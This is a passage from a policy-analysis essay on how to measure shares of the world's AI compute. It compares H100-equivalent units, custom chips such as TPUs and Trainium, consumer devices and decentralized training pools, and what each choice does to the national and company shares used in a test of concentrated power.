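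**Money** figures are available in company accounts, and in principle a chip's price reflects everything buyers value in it, including memory and software. But the price also includes the seller's profit. You and colleagues estimate that a B200, the B300's predecessor, costs about $6,000 to produce, while Epoch AI's price for it is $37,000. Google designs its own chips and pays Broadcom a smaller markup, so an H100e of capacity costs it about $5,000 with the TPU v7, compared with $17,000 for a B300 buyer. A total in dollars would therefore understate Google's share of compute. The total could also change while the chips stayed the same. Epoch AI, for example, plans to revise the price of TPUs now that companies other than Google, such as Anthropic, are to buy them.

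Arithmetic speed seems the best single unit for a test of concentrated power because it is public for nearly every chip, fits training well, and isn't distorted by profit margins. A second figure for memory bandwidth is worth reporting when the concern is running many copies of a model, because the H100e could then understate China's position by more than half.

### China's 18% and 10%

The best-known example of a share that depends on the unit comes from Epoch AI's October 2026 study of chip imports. Epoch AI reports that China has about 10% of the compute that countries have acquired since 2022, but about 18% of the chips. Dividing each share of compute by the matching share of chips (10/18 for China, 90/82 for the rest of the world) shows that the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes this to China's heavier reliance on lower-performance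 models and to export controls.

In the sales data, 70% of the chips made for China are H20s or Huawei's older 910Bs. The H20s number about 1.5 million and are worth 0.15 of an H100 each, while the 600,000 910Bs are worth roughly 0.35 each. Chips made for China average 0.36 of an H100 overall, compared with 0.96 for chips made for everyone else.

That gap is wider than the one in the imports study, and smuggling can account for the difference, since smuggled chips are mostly fast ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e, which it puts at roughly a third of China's total compute. If each was a single H100, moving them to China's total raises its share of chips from 14% to 17.6% and its share of operations from 6% to 9.7%. The close match with the imports study's 18% and 10% must be partly luck, because the imports data run into 2026, but it suggests that the two datasets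 describe the same fleet.

Both percentages are correct, but either could mislead a reader who sees it alone. The 18% could suggest that China has nearly a fifth of the world's capacity to train models, while the 10% doesn't show how many inference chips it has. The United States has a majority by either measure. If China's share rises from 10% to 18% and all the other countries' shares shrink in proportion, the American share falls from 72% to about 66%.

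### Peak speed and real speed

All of these conversions use published specifications, which chips rarely reach in practice because they also spend time reading memory, exchanging data with other chips and running imperfect software. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the use of peak figures as one of the shortcomings of datasheet speeds.

If every chip reached the same fraction of its peak performance, the shortfall wouldn't affect shares, but the fractions differ. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 have nearly identical ratings, 2.54 and 2.53 H100e. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* measured them running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 75 tokens per second for each user. The B200 produced 255 tokens per second per chip and the MI355X produced 91. The B300, which has more memory than the B200, produced slightly less than it, 247, though it leads at 100 tokens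 per second per user. Each chip ran different software, which surely accounts for some of the gap. Chinese chips may also fall short of their ratings because of software. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei still has to mature the software that determines how much of its hardware people can use.

The H100-equivalent also leaves out how well chips are networked. It takes 668,000 H20s to match the rated arithmetic of 100,000 H100s, so their owner must link and coordinate nearly seven times as many chips. The two fleets are unlikely to be equally useful for one large training run. Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting far more of them into a single high-speed system, but that system's H100-equivalent total would be the same if the links were slow.

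The usual defense of peak figures is that no better figures exist for the whole world. Companies publish datasheets but seldom disclose what their fleets achieve, and they would have an incentive to understate it if a legal limit depended on it. Measured performance also varies with the conditions of the test. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes November test results for a newer system, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced about 48,900 tokens per second, but users could wait nine seconds for an answer to begin. With five requests, it produced about 800 tokens per second, and users could wait a fifth of a second. Software also changes the results, and Chen, Patel and Nishball say in *InferenceMAX* (2025) that it improves every day. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a test from Edinburgh and Imperial College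 London, does not name a best chip because the cheapest and the fastest are rarely the same.

It is possible to work out how large an error in the peak figures would have to be. Let k be the work that an actor's chips do per rated operation, relative to everyone else's. An actor with share s by peak speed then has a real share of

s′ = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

and this equals one half when k = (1 − s) / s. Google, at 25%, would have a majority only if its chips did three times as much per rated operation as everyone else's. If they did 20% more, its share would be 28.6%, and with 20% less it would be 21.1%. The United States would lose its majority if its chips did less than 39% as much as foreign ones. The MI355X did fall that far behind the B200 in SemiAnalysis' test, but Americans own most of the best-supported chips, so a correction would probably raise the US share. China's 10% would become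 5.3% if its chips did half as much.

A middle course is to keep using specifications but include more of them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) proposes an index for Epoch AI that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Its unit is the GB300, a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large linked systems. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An owner who bought nothing during that year would have kept 38% of its original share by 8-bit compute but only 22% by inference capacity. The index therefore favors recent buyers even more than the H100-equivalent does.

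### What 4-bit numbers would change

The choice of 8-bit numbers will also become outdated. SemiAnalysis' comparison above used a 4-bit format, which halves the size of a model's weights and lets the newest chips calculate faster. The H100 can store 4-bit weights, but it has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and must first convert them to a longer format, so its peak speed stays at 1,979 trillion operations per second. The B300's peak rises from 5,000 trillion to 15,000 trillion, so it counts as 7.6 H100s instead of 2.5.

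The TPU v7 has no 4-bit arithmetic either. It almost matches the B300 in the 8-bit unit, but in a 4-bit unit the B300 would count as more than three TPUs. Across the sales data for 2022 to October 2025, switching to the 4-bit unit would raise the share of Nvidia's B200 and B300 from 35% of the world total to 56%. The TPUs' share would fall from 17% to about 11%, Google's overall share from 23% to 18%, and the share of chips made for China from 6% to 4%.

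These shares would be the relevant ones if everyone ran models in 4-bit formats and arithmetic were the bottleneck. Training still relies mostly on longer numbers, so for training they would overstate the newest Nvidia chips about two- or threefold relative to an H100. TPP is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the B300 some credit for its 4-bit speed without tripling its score. Switching to a different format later would change the shares substantially even if everyone still had the same chips, so anyone comparing shares over several years has to recalculate the earlier ones in the new unit.

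## Should chips that companies design for themselves count?

About three-quarters of Google's AI compute comes from TPUs, which no other company owned before 2026. Google's share of the world total therefore depends much more than any other owner's on whether custom chips are counted. It is about 25% if they are included and 6% to 8% if they are not.

### The chips and their users

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom turns that architecture into a physical design and places the orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs and also rents them out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025.

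Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought, designs the Trainium chips, and Epoch AI names Marvell and Alchip as outside design partners. The main user is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, Anthropic was using about 58% of all Trainium2s.

Meta builds a chip called MTIA with Broadcom, mainly to rank posts and ads, and Microsoft has put its own chip, Maia, into some of its data centers. Huawei's Ascend differs because Huawei sells it to other Chinese companies. Few buyers outside China want one, since they can get better American chips and the US government has warned that using Ascends may lead to penalties.

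A total built from chip sellers' revenue can easily miss chips that companies design for themselves. Nvidia's accounts include the GPUs it sells to Meta, but Google records no sale when it installs a TPU in its own building. The only public trace is a payment included in Broadcom's total revenue. Amazon leaves even less of a trace because it does more of the design work itself. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, whereas an H100, which is rated one and a half times as fast, sells for more than $20,000.

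### Shares with and without them

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held 3.73 million H100-equivalents of TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips. Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2s, each equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100. Together with some older chips, these came to about 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI treats Amazon's recent Nvidia purchases as about equal to Google's, so the table assumes the same Nvidia fleet for both. Chinese companies had about 710,000 H100-equivalents of Ascends and 400,000 of legally imported Nvidia chips.

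| Chips counted | World total (million H100e) | Google | Amazon | Chinese owners | Five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tracked chips | 20.0 | 25% | 11% | 5.5% | 71% |
| Without TPUs | 16.3 | 7.6% | 14% | 6.8% | 64% |
| Without TPUs and Trainium | 15.3 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 62% |
| Without TPUs, Trainium and Ascend | 14.6 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 2.7% | 65% |

Using round numbers of 5 million for Google, 4 million of it TPUs, Google's share without TPUs would be 1/16, or about 6%. The gap between that and 7.6% is well within the uncertainty about how many Nvidia chips Google owns, which alone could put the share anywhere from 6% to almost 10%.

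Leaving out custom chips also changes which company has the largest share. Google leads when all chips count, but without TPUs and Trainium it falls behind Meta and Microsoft, which is Nvidia's biggest customer. Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia and AMD chips would make up 15% of the smaller total. The five hyperscalers together keep their majority in every row, because they also buy most of the chips Nvidia sells.

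Excluding American custom chips from the total raises China's share, but excluding Ascend chips too cuts it by more than half. A rule that excluded chips because outsiders can't easily buy them would probably have to exclude Ascends, and so miss China's largest source of new compute.

### Working out the number of TPUs from Broadcom's accounts

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI estimates the number from what Google pays for them:

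N = R × c × g × (1 − m) / k

Here R is Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, c is the fraction of it that comes from custom accelerators, g is Google's part of that fraction, m is Broadcom's profit margin and k is the cost of producing one TPU.

Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips, including networking chips, in its 2025 financial year. Its executives said that custom accelerators made up about 65% of this, or $13 billion. Analysts' estimates suggest that Google accounted for about 90% of the $13 billion, or a little under $12 billion. If Google's payments to Broadcom grew by about 75% in 2025, as its total capital spending did, they would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion, which is close to that estimate. The figure for Google's 2024 payments is more certain because Broadcom's only other large customer for these chips that year was Meta, which had to disclose its payments because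 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board.

To estimate the price of each TPU model, Epoch AI first adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and remaining parts. The v6e, the main model of early 2025, costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and the newer v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500. Epoch AI then divides the cost by one minus the margin, so at a 60% margin a chip that costs $1,000 to make is priced at $2,500. Its median prices are $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the v7. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, at an implied average price of about $6,000.

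The margin is one of the weak points. Epoch AI considers anything from 50% to 65% plausible. UBS, a bank, estimated 55%, while Tan rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50% and hinted at something above 60%. With revenue and production cost per chip held fixed, a 50% margin implies 43% more chips than a 65% margin.

The other weak point is the mix of chip models. By the unit counts in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, a v5e is worth 0.20 of an H100 and a v6e 0.93. A billion dollars would buy about 370,000 v5e's, equivalent to 74,000 H100s, or 244,000 v6e's, equivalent to 226,000. Broadcom's revenue would be the same in either case. Little public information exists on when production switched from one model to the next, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts.

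### What a revision does to the shares

In January 2026 those experts persuaded Epoch AI that Google moves to new TPU models faster than it had assumed. Epoch AI changed the production mix in its estimates and assumed slightly lower margins for Broadcom. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%.

The 25% baseline already includes this change. Undoing it would lower the TPU fleet from 3.73 million H100-equivalents to 2.74 million and Google's share to 21%. Another increase of the same size would raise the fleet to 5.07 million and the share to 29.5%. A single revision can therefore move Google's share by four or five percentage points, enough to put it outside the current estimate's 90% range of 3.07 million to 4.55 million H100-equivalents, or 22% to 28% of the total. No plausible revision would give Google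 a majority, because the TPU estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 3.7.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon, by contrast, fell. It had first put the number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, based on satellite images of two large data centers, company statements and guesses about what fraction of the chips those sites held. Then Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its figure in March. With the old figure, Amazon would have had about 14% of world compute instead of 11%. The correction also raised Google's share by almost a percentage point, although Google's own chips had not changed.

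Even the number of chips is uncertain for Huawei. Epoch AI uses a figure of about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, close to SemiAnalysis' figure. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, though it may have meant only chips made entirely within China. If 200,000 was the total, and all of them were the faster 910C, China's share would fall from 5.5% to 3.7%. Cambricon publishes its unit sales, and its 135,000 chips from 2024 and 2025 would add less than 0.2 percentage points to China's share.

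These errors are a reason to require disclosure. Estimates based on satellite images and supply chains were wrong by more than a million chips before Amazon largely settled the question with one sentence in its earnings report.

### What is missing without MTIA and Maia

Epoch AI leaves the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves out of its ownership data because the volumes are small. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most were probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Half a million of them at a fifth of an H100 each would add 100,000 H100-equivalents, raising Meta's share from 11.5% to 12% and lowering Google's by about 0.1 points. Too little information is public about Microsoft's Maia chips to make even a rough calculation like this.

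Epoch AI judges that all the chips it doesn't track, including those of Intel and several startups, probably amount to less than 10% of the world's stock. Even if they made up 10%, counting them would leave Google's share no lower than 22.5%. The effect on Microsoft's share is harder to estimate because nobody outside the company knows how much of the untracked compute comes from its Maia chips.

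The omission mattered little at the end of 2025 but will matter more with time. In September 2026, Broadcom's Hock Tan told analysts that shipments of Meta's and OpenAI's custom chips were increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. A total that covers only established chip families could miss OpenAI's first large fleet of its own chips.

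### TPUs are now for sale

TPU production has grown quickly since the baseline date. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the average chip also became more powerful, going from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. In three months, Broadcom shipped more than half as much TPU capacity as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. If the world's stock was still growing 2.6-fold a year, it gained almost 9 million H100-equivalents in those three months, and TPUs made up a little under a quarter of the increase.

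Google no longer gets all the TPUs it designs. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reported that Google would start selling whole TPU systems to other companies and that Anthropic wanted at least a million chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of the v7 through Broadcom, which planned to deliver 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI converts that gigawatt to about 600,000 chips, at 1,700 watts each including the rest of the server equipment. Those chips would have a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If the world total kept growing at the same rate, it would be about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so counting Anthropic's chips as Google's would overstate Google's share by nearly 3 percentage points.

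The ownership of these chips is also unclear. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a financing arrangement with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and the first $35 billion of it went to Anthropic's gigawatt. In *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, Michael Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. The legal owner of a leased system may be an investment vehicle that never runs a model. Since five years is most of a chip's working life, it makes more sense to credit the chips to Anthropic. Epoch AI's informal rule of assigning chips to whoever controls them would probably give the same result.

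Google's TPUs are set to gain more outside customers. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic's next agreement covers roughly 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, which would be 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the v7's efficiency. According to Parekh, Oracle will offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027 and OpenAI plans to buy some. A rule written in 2025 to exclude "chips that are never sold" would have left out every TPU, but in 2027 it would exclude a TPU in Google's data center and include an identical one in Oracle's.

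### Do custom chips belong in the total?

People who would leave these chips out can argue that they are hard to get and use. A startup can buy Nvidia's GPUs or rent them from dozens of cloud companies, but it can't order Microsoft's Maia. Most AI developers also write for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and have to adapt their programs to run on anything else. An expert quoted in Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* calls software Google's biggest challenge in this market.

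Both points are about other people's access to the chips, whereas a test of concentrated power measures what the owner can do with them. Google's engineers already know how to program TPUs, and the company trains Gemini on them. If rivals can't obtain an equivalent, Google's advantage is greater. For anyone with enough money and staff, the software obstacle is also smaller than it used to be. Anthropic has run much of its work on Trainium and TPUs, and OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to adapt its most advanced models to TPUs.

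If TPUs do less work than their ratings imply, discounting them would be more accurate than either counting them in full or leaving them out. Leaving them out is accurate only if they do no work at all. If each TPU did half the work of an Nvidia chip with the same rating, Google's true share would be 17%. Counting TPUs in full would overstate that share by 8 percentage points, and excluding them would understate it by more than 9. Excluding them is more accurate than counting them in full only if a TPU does less than about 45% of the work its rating implies.

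Excluding custom chips would also reward companies for using them to get around legal limits. A company close to a limit could lower its measured share by replacing Nvidia's chips with its own, while its real capacity stayed the same or grew. For example, a company with 60% of the world's compute, three-quarters of it in chips of its own design, would have a measured share of 15 parts in 55, or 27%. This incentive may soon matter a good deal, since TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) describes a planned output in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments.

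For these reasons, a total meant to measure power over AI should include custom chips, even though that widens the margin of error. A total without them suits questions about the chip market, much as competition authorities sometimes exclude what a firm makes only for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is about 65% of the 20 million total, but 85% when TPUs and Trainium are excluded. The 85% figure better describes the options of a buyer with no chip of its own.

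## Should phones, PCs, gaming cards and cars count?

Phones, games consoles and many new cars have circuits for the same arithmetic as an H100, but far fewer of them. By a rough estimate, all consumer devices together have a capacity of about 35 million H100-equivalents, compared with 20 million in data centers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI doesn't count consumer devices. Including them would probably mean the United States no longer had a majority, so there needs to be a good reason to leave them out. The main argument is that it's hard for anyone to make these devices work together.

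### A rough count

The estimate multiplies the number of each kind of device by its average 8-bit speed, then divides the result by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second.

Gaming graphics cards are the fastest of these devices and the best documented. The market analyst Jon Peddie forecasts 152 million desktop cards in use by 2029 in *Global add-in board market* (2025), and 193 million by 2030 in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. These forecasts exclude gaming laptops. According to GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q1’26 Market Watch report*, Peddie's firm expects 3 billion PC graphics processors of all kinds by 2029, with separate graphics chips in 12% of PCs, so there could be as many as 360 million separate chips. At the low end, Newsbytes.PH (2026) reports Nvidia's figure of more than 100 million PCs with its RTX cards, which have dedicated AI circuits.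 A middle figure of 200 million seems reasonable.

The best guide to the speed of gaming cards is the monthly survey of users of Steam, an online games store. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* reports that the most common cards in November 2026 were the RTX 5070 and the RTX 3060. Based on their specifications, they perform about 247 trillion and 102 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, respectively. Many people have older or cheaper cards, so the estimate uses an average of 150 trillion. Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia Boasts Premium AI PC Experience With GeForce RTX Cards* gives Nvidia's range as 100 trillion to more than 1,300 trillion, but the top of that range matches the RTX 4090's sparse speed, which is double its dense speed. At 150 trillion each, 200 million cards perform 3 × 10²² operations per second, or about 15 million H100e.

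Many new PCs also have a small AI chip beside the main processor. Tech4Gamers puts the AI chip's speed at 10 to 45 trillion operations per second. PC makers received 61.4 million processors in the third quarter of 2026, according to Peddie's *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, or roughly 245 million a year at that rate. The estimate assumes that about one year's worth of the PCs in use have an AI chip.

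The other figures are rougher. About 5 billion smartphones are in use. Apple rates the AI circuits in its iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, but most phones are older or much cheaper, and the average of 5 trillion is a guess. Microsoft rates the Xbox Series X at 49 trillion, and most other consoles are slower. Most cars have only a weak chip for tasks such as emergency braking, so the estimate counts only the roughly 20 million with a computer for automated driving. Tesla's 2019 driving computer performs 144 trillion operations per second.

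| Device | Millions in use | Average 8-bit speed (trillion/s) | Million H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics cards | 200 (100–300) | 150 (100–250) | 15.2 | 5.1–38 |
| Phones | 5,000 (4,000–6,000) | 5 (2–15) | 12.6 | 4.0–45 |
| PCs with AI chips | 250 (100–400) | 30 (10–45) | 3.8 | 0.5–9.1 |
| Consoles | 150 (100–200) | 30 (20–50) | 2.3 | 1.0–5.1 |
| Cars | 20 (10–40) | 150 (70–300) | 1.5 | 0.4–6.1 |
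| Total | | | 35 | 11–104 |

The low and high ends of the bottom row would be right only if every guess were wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well inside them. Gaming cards and phones make up nearly 80% of the middle estimate, and the phone figure is the one most likely to be badly off. The estimate also depends on the unit. By memory bandwidth, the RTX 5070 counts as a fifth of an H100 instead of an eighth, and the RTX 3060 as about a tenth instead of a twentieth.

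Consumer devices' share of AI compute is shrinking quickly. In *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) counts 11.2 million desktop graphics cards shipped in the third quarter and 3.75 million data-center GPUs. The desktop cards would add 1.4 million H100e if they were all RTX 5070s, and the data-center GPUs would add about 9.5 million if they were all B300s. Card sales are weak partly because AI data centers' demand for memory has pushed up the price of graphics cards. Peddie expects annual card shipments to fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. Nvidia's revenue is tilted even further toward data centers. PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming* reports $75.2 billion in a quarter from data centers and $6.4 billion from PCs, consoles, cars, robots and similar devices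 combined.

### What this does to the shares

Calculating the new US share with the formula for adding a category requires p, the fraction of consumer capacity in the United States. Americans are about 4% of the world's people and earn about a quarter of its income. Phones are distributed more like people and gaming cards more like income, so 15% is a plausible value for p. The table starts from a US share of 72% and adds the low, middle and high estimates of consumer capacity to the data-center total at three dates. The 2026 totals assume 2.6-fold annual growth.

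| Consumer capacity added | End of 2025 (20 million) | Mid-2026 (32 million) | End of 2026 (52 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million H100e | 52% | 57% | 62% |
| 35 million H100e | 36% | 42% | 49% |
| 104 million H100e | 24% | 28% | 34% |

With the middle estimate, the US share falls below half at all three dates. The middle column is the fairest, because the 72% includes chips delivered in 2026. The US share was probably nearer 68% at the end of 2025, and starting from 68% would put even the top figure in the first column just below half. The assumption about where the devices are matters less. With the middle estimate in mid-2026, the US share would be 40% if a tenth of the devices were in the US and 47% if a quarter were.

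The United States would soon regain its majority, though. With 35 million H100e of consumer devices and p at 15%, it has more than half of the total once data centers hold about 56 million H100e. At the recent growth rate, that would happen around January 2027, even if no American company overtook a competitor. Under a legal test that counted consumer devices, the country could therefore lack a majority one year and have one the next only because those devices had become a smaller share of the total.

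China has about 17% of the world's people and a similar share of its income. If it also has about 17% of the world's consumer devices, counting them would raise its share of AI compute in mid-2026 from 10% to about 14%. Companies' shares would fall far more than countries' shares, because consumers own most of these devices. Counting them would reduce Google's share at the end of 2025 from 25% to 9%, and the five hyperscalers' combined share from 71% to 26%.

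### Why billions of devices don't add up to one computer

Most of these devices have too little **memory** for large models. In the November Steam survey, 35% of machines had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and only 2.3% had 24, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). These figures are shaky. TechPowerUp notes that the shares with 8 and 12 gigabytes each jumped by about 8 percentage points in a month while the mix of cards barely changed, possibly because of a reporting bug. Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, had already suspected an anomaly in the summer's data. But in every version of the survey, the typical card has far less memory than the H100's 80 gigabytes. The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 4 bits each, would fill a hundred 8-gigabyte cards. Training takes much more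 memory, because the machine also stores the corrections to each weight. At a common figure of 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-gigabyte card can train a model of only half a billion parameters by itself.

**Home internet connections** are the next obstacle. In ordinary training, each chip works through part of a batch of data, and then all the chips combine their corrections before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* says the chips update one another several times per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if they did this over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving a 32-bit correction for each takes

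2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. Training the model took some 235,000 such updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years. Researchers have since found ways to send much less data, but these have costs of their own.

**Heat and electricity** keep devices far from their rated speeds. A phone has no fan, so it slows down within minutes under heavy load, and a chip drawing 5 watts would empty a typical phone battery in three or four hours. Gaming cards can run all day, but their owners would pay for the power, and the cards are inefficient. At about 200 watts each, 200 million of them would draw 40 gigawatts, nearly four times as much as H100s with the same total capacity.

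**Availability** depends on owners' habits. They switch off their PCs, take their phones out of Wi-Fi range and want to use their graphics cards in the evening. A device that is free for eight hours a day can contribute at most a third of its capacity, and the pool has to handle machines that disconnect in the middle of a job.

The last obstacle is **consent**, because a pool has to persuade or pay each owner, while a hyperscaler can assign a million chips to a new project with one decision. If 1% of gaming-card owners each joined for eight hours a day, about 670,000 cards would be running at any time, with a rated capacity of 50,000 H100e. That is a quarter of 1% of the data-center total at the end of 2025, before any loss from slow connections.

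### What pools have achieved so far

The largest volunteer pool was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. In spring 2020, when it began studying the coronavirus, people worldwide lent it their home computers. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the 500 fastest listed supercomputers combined. At that speed, 100 days of AI training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

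Folding@home is good evidence about consent because it shows how many people will join for a cause they care about, and how few they are. If today's 200 million gaming cards average 20 trillion 32-bit operations per second, Folding@home's 2020 peak equals about 0.06% of their combined capacity. The share was higher in 2020, when cards were slower, but surely still small. Folding@home is weaker evidence about training, since each volunteer's computer could simulate its own piece of a protein's motion and send back the result without waiting for the others.

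To train models over the internet, developers first had to reduce the amount of data that machines send each other. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, a method in which each machine or group of machines (a node) trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with the others'. This cuts the data they send about 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Nodes can send even less by rounding each change to 8 or 4 bits, or by sending only the largest changes. A different approach splits the model into pieces so that no node has to hold all of it, which allows machines with little memory to take part.

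| Project | Size | Hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, 2020 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak | Home computers |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect), 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 6 × 10²² operations | Whole model on each node: 160 GB |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect), 2025 | 32 billion parameters, over 800 nodes | Whole model to generate text: 64 GB at 16 bits |
| Consilience (Nous Research), 2025 | 40 billion parameters | Whole model on each node: 640 GB |
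| Volunteer run (Pluralis Research), 2025 | 7.5 billion parameters | A piece of the model, small enough for consumer cards |
| Covenant72B (Covenant AI), under way at the end of 2025 | 72 billion parameters, 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second | Whole model on each node: about 1.2 TB |

The sizes are from Epoch AI. The memory figures for training again assume 16 bytes per parameter, though a developer with clever software could use less. Even so, nearly all the recent runs appear to have used data-center chips. A Covenant72B node would need four B300s or about seventy 16-gigabyte gaming cards. "Decentralized" in these projects mostly means that several server owners work together over the internet. The data-center total already includes most of their chips, so counting phones and gaming PCs would add nothing for these projects.

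The run by Pluralis Research is the best evidence for consumer hardware, because splitting the model makes gaming cards useful. The company also makes the strongest claim for the idea, arguing in *Decentralized Training Looms* that no fundamental technical barrier remains, even though internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center. Pluralis has a business to promote, but Epoch AI reaches a similar view on bandwidth after reviewing over 100 papers. Epoch AI doubts whether such projects can gather enough machines. The largest runs so far used about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models of 2025. The largest network active when Epoch AI wrote, which was training Covenant72B, did as much useful work as about 1,500 H100s running at 30% of their peak, or less than a hundredth of 1% of the world's data-center total.

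Training also becomes less efficient as it is spread over more nodes. In tests of DiLoCo, going from one node to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI calculates that if the same loss recurs with each eightfold increase, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to get the same result. The 670,000 gaming cards in the earlier example would need nearly fourteen times as much, so their 50,000 H100e would achieve no more than fewer than 4,000 could in one place. The largest data centers at the end of 2025 had about 300,000. Nobody has tested the method near that scale, so the real loss of efficiency could be much smaller or much larger.

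The argument for taking pools seriously is that they are growing quickly. The compute used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest centralized runs, and at those rates the pools would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will. It thinks networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, using Folding@home as a guide for the lower figure and Bitcoin for the higher one. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data center, which shows that paying people can attract far more hardware than relying on volunteers. But Bitcoin miners buy special-purpose machines and run them in warehouses. If members of an AI network were paid as well, they would presumably buy data-center chips, which an ordinary count of chip sales would include.

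Newer training methods suit scattered machines somewhat better. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training step favors the best ones. Producing the attempts takes most of the compute but little communication. In INTELLECT-2, the nodes that produced them used four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the model. If more training works this way, consumer devices with enough memory to run the model will become more useful to a pool.

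Long-distance training does not always mean that compute is spreading to more owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates communities that train over the internet from hyperscalers that link several of their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the second kind, with a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Methods designed for slow connections also make it easier for a company that already has a large share of compute to use all of it at once.

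### What one device can do alone

A device can be useful without being pooled with others. An 8-gigabyte card can hold a model with 14 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which takes up 7 gigabytes and leaves a little memory for the conversation. The 12-gigabyte RTX 5070 has enough memory bandwidth to produce up to 96 tokens per second from that model for one person. NVIDIA (2026) says that its RTX Spark PCs, more expensive machines announced in June, can run models with 120 billion parameters without a data center.

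Whether these devices count against someone's control of AI depends on what control means. If the fear is that a company could decide who gets to use AI at all, a laptop with an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) offers protection, because the model keeps working even if every cloud provider closes the owner's account. H100-equivalents (H100e) are a bad measure of this protection. A billion phones too weak to run a good model would add several million H100e to the total without giving anyone an alternative, whereas ten million capable laptops would add less and help ten million people. A better measure would be how many people have a device that can run a useful model, and how far that model is behind the best one. The protection also depends on somebody with a large cluster training the open model and choosing to release it.

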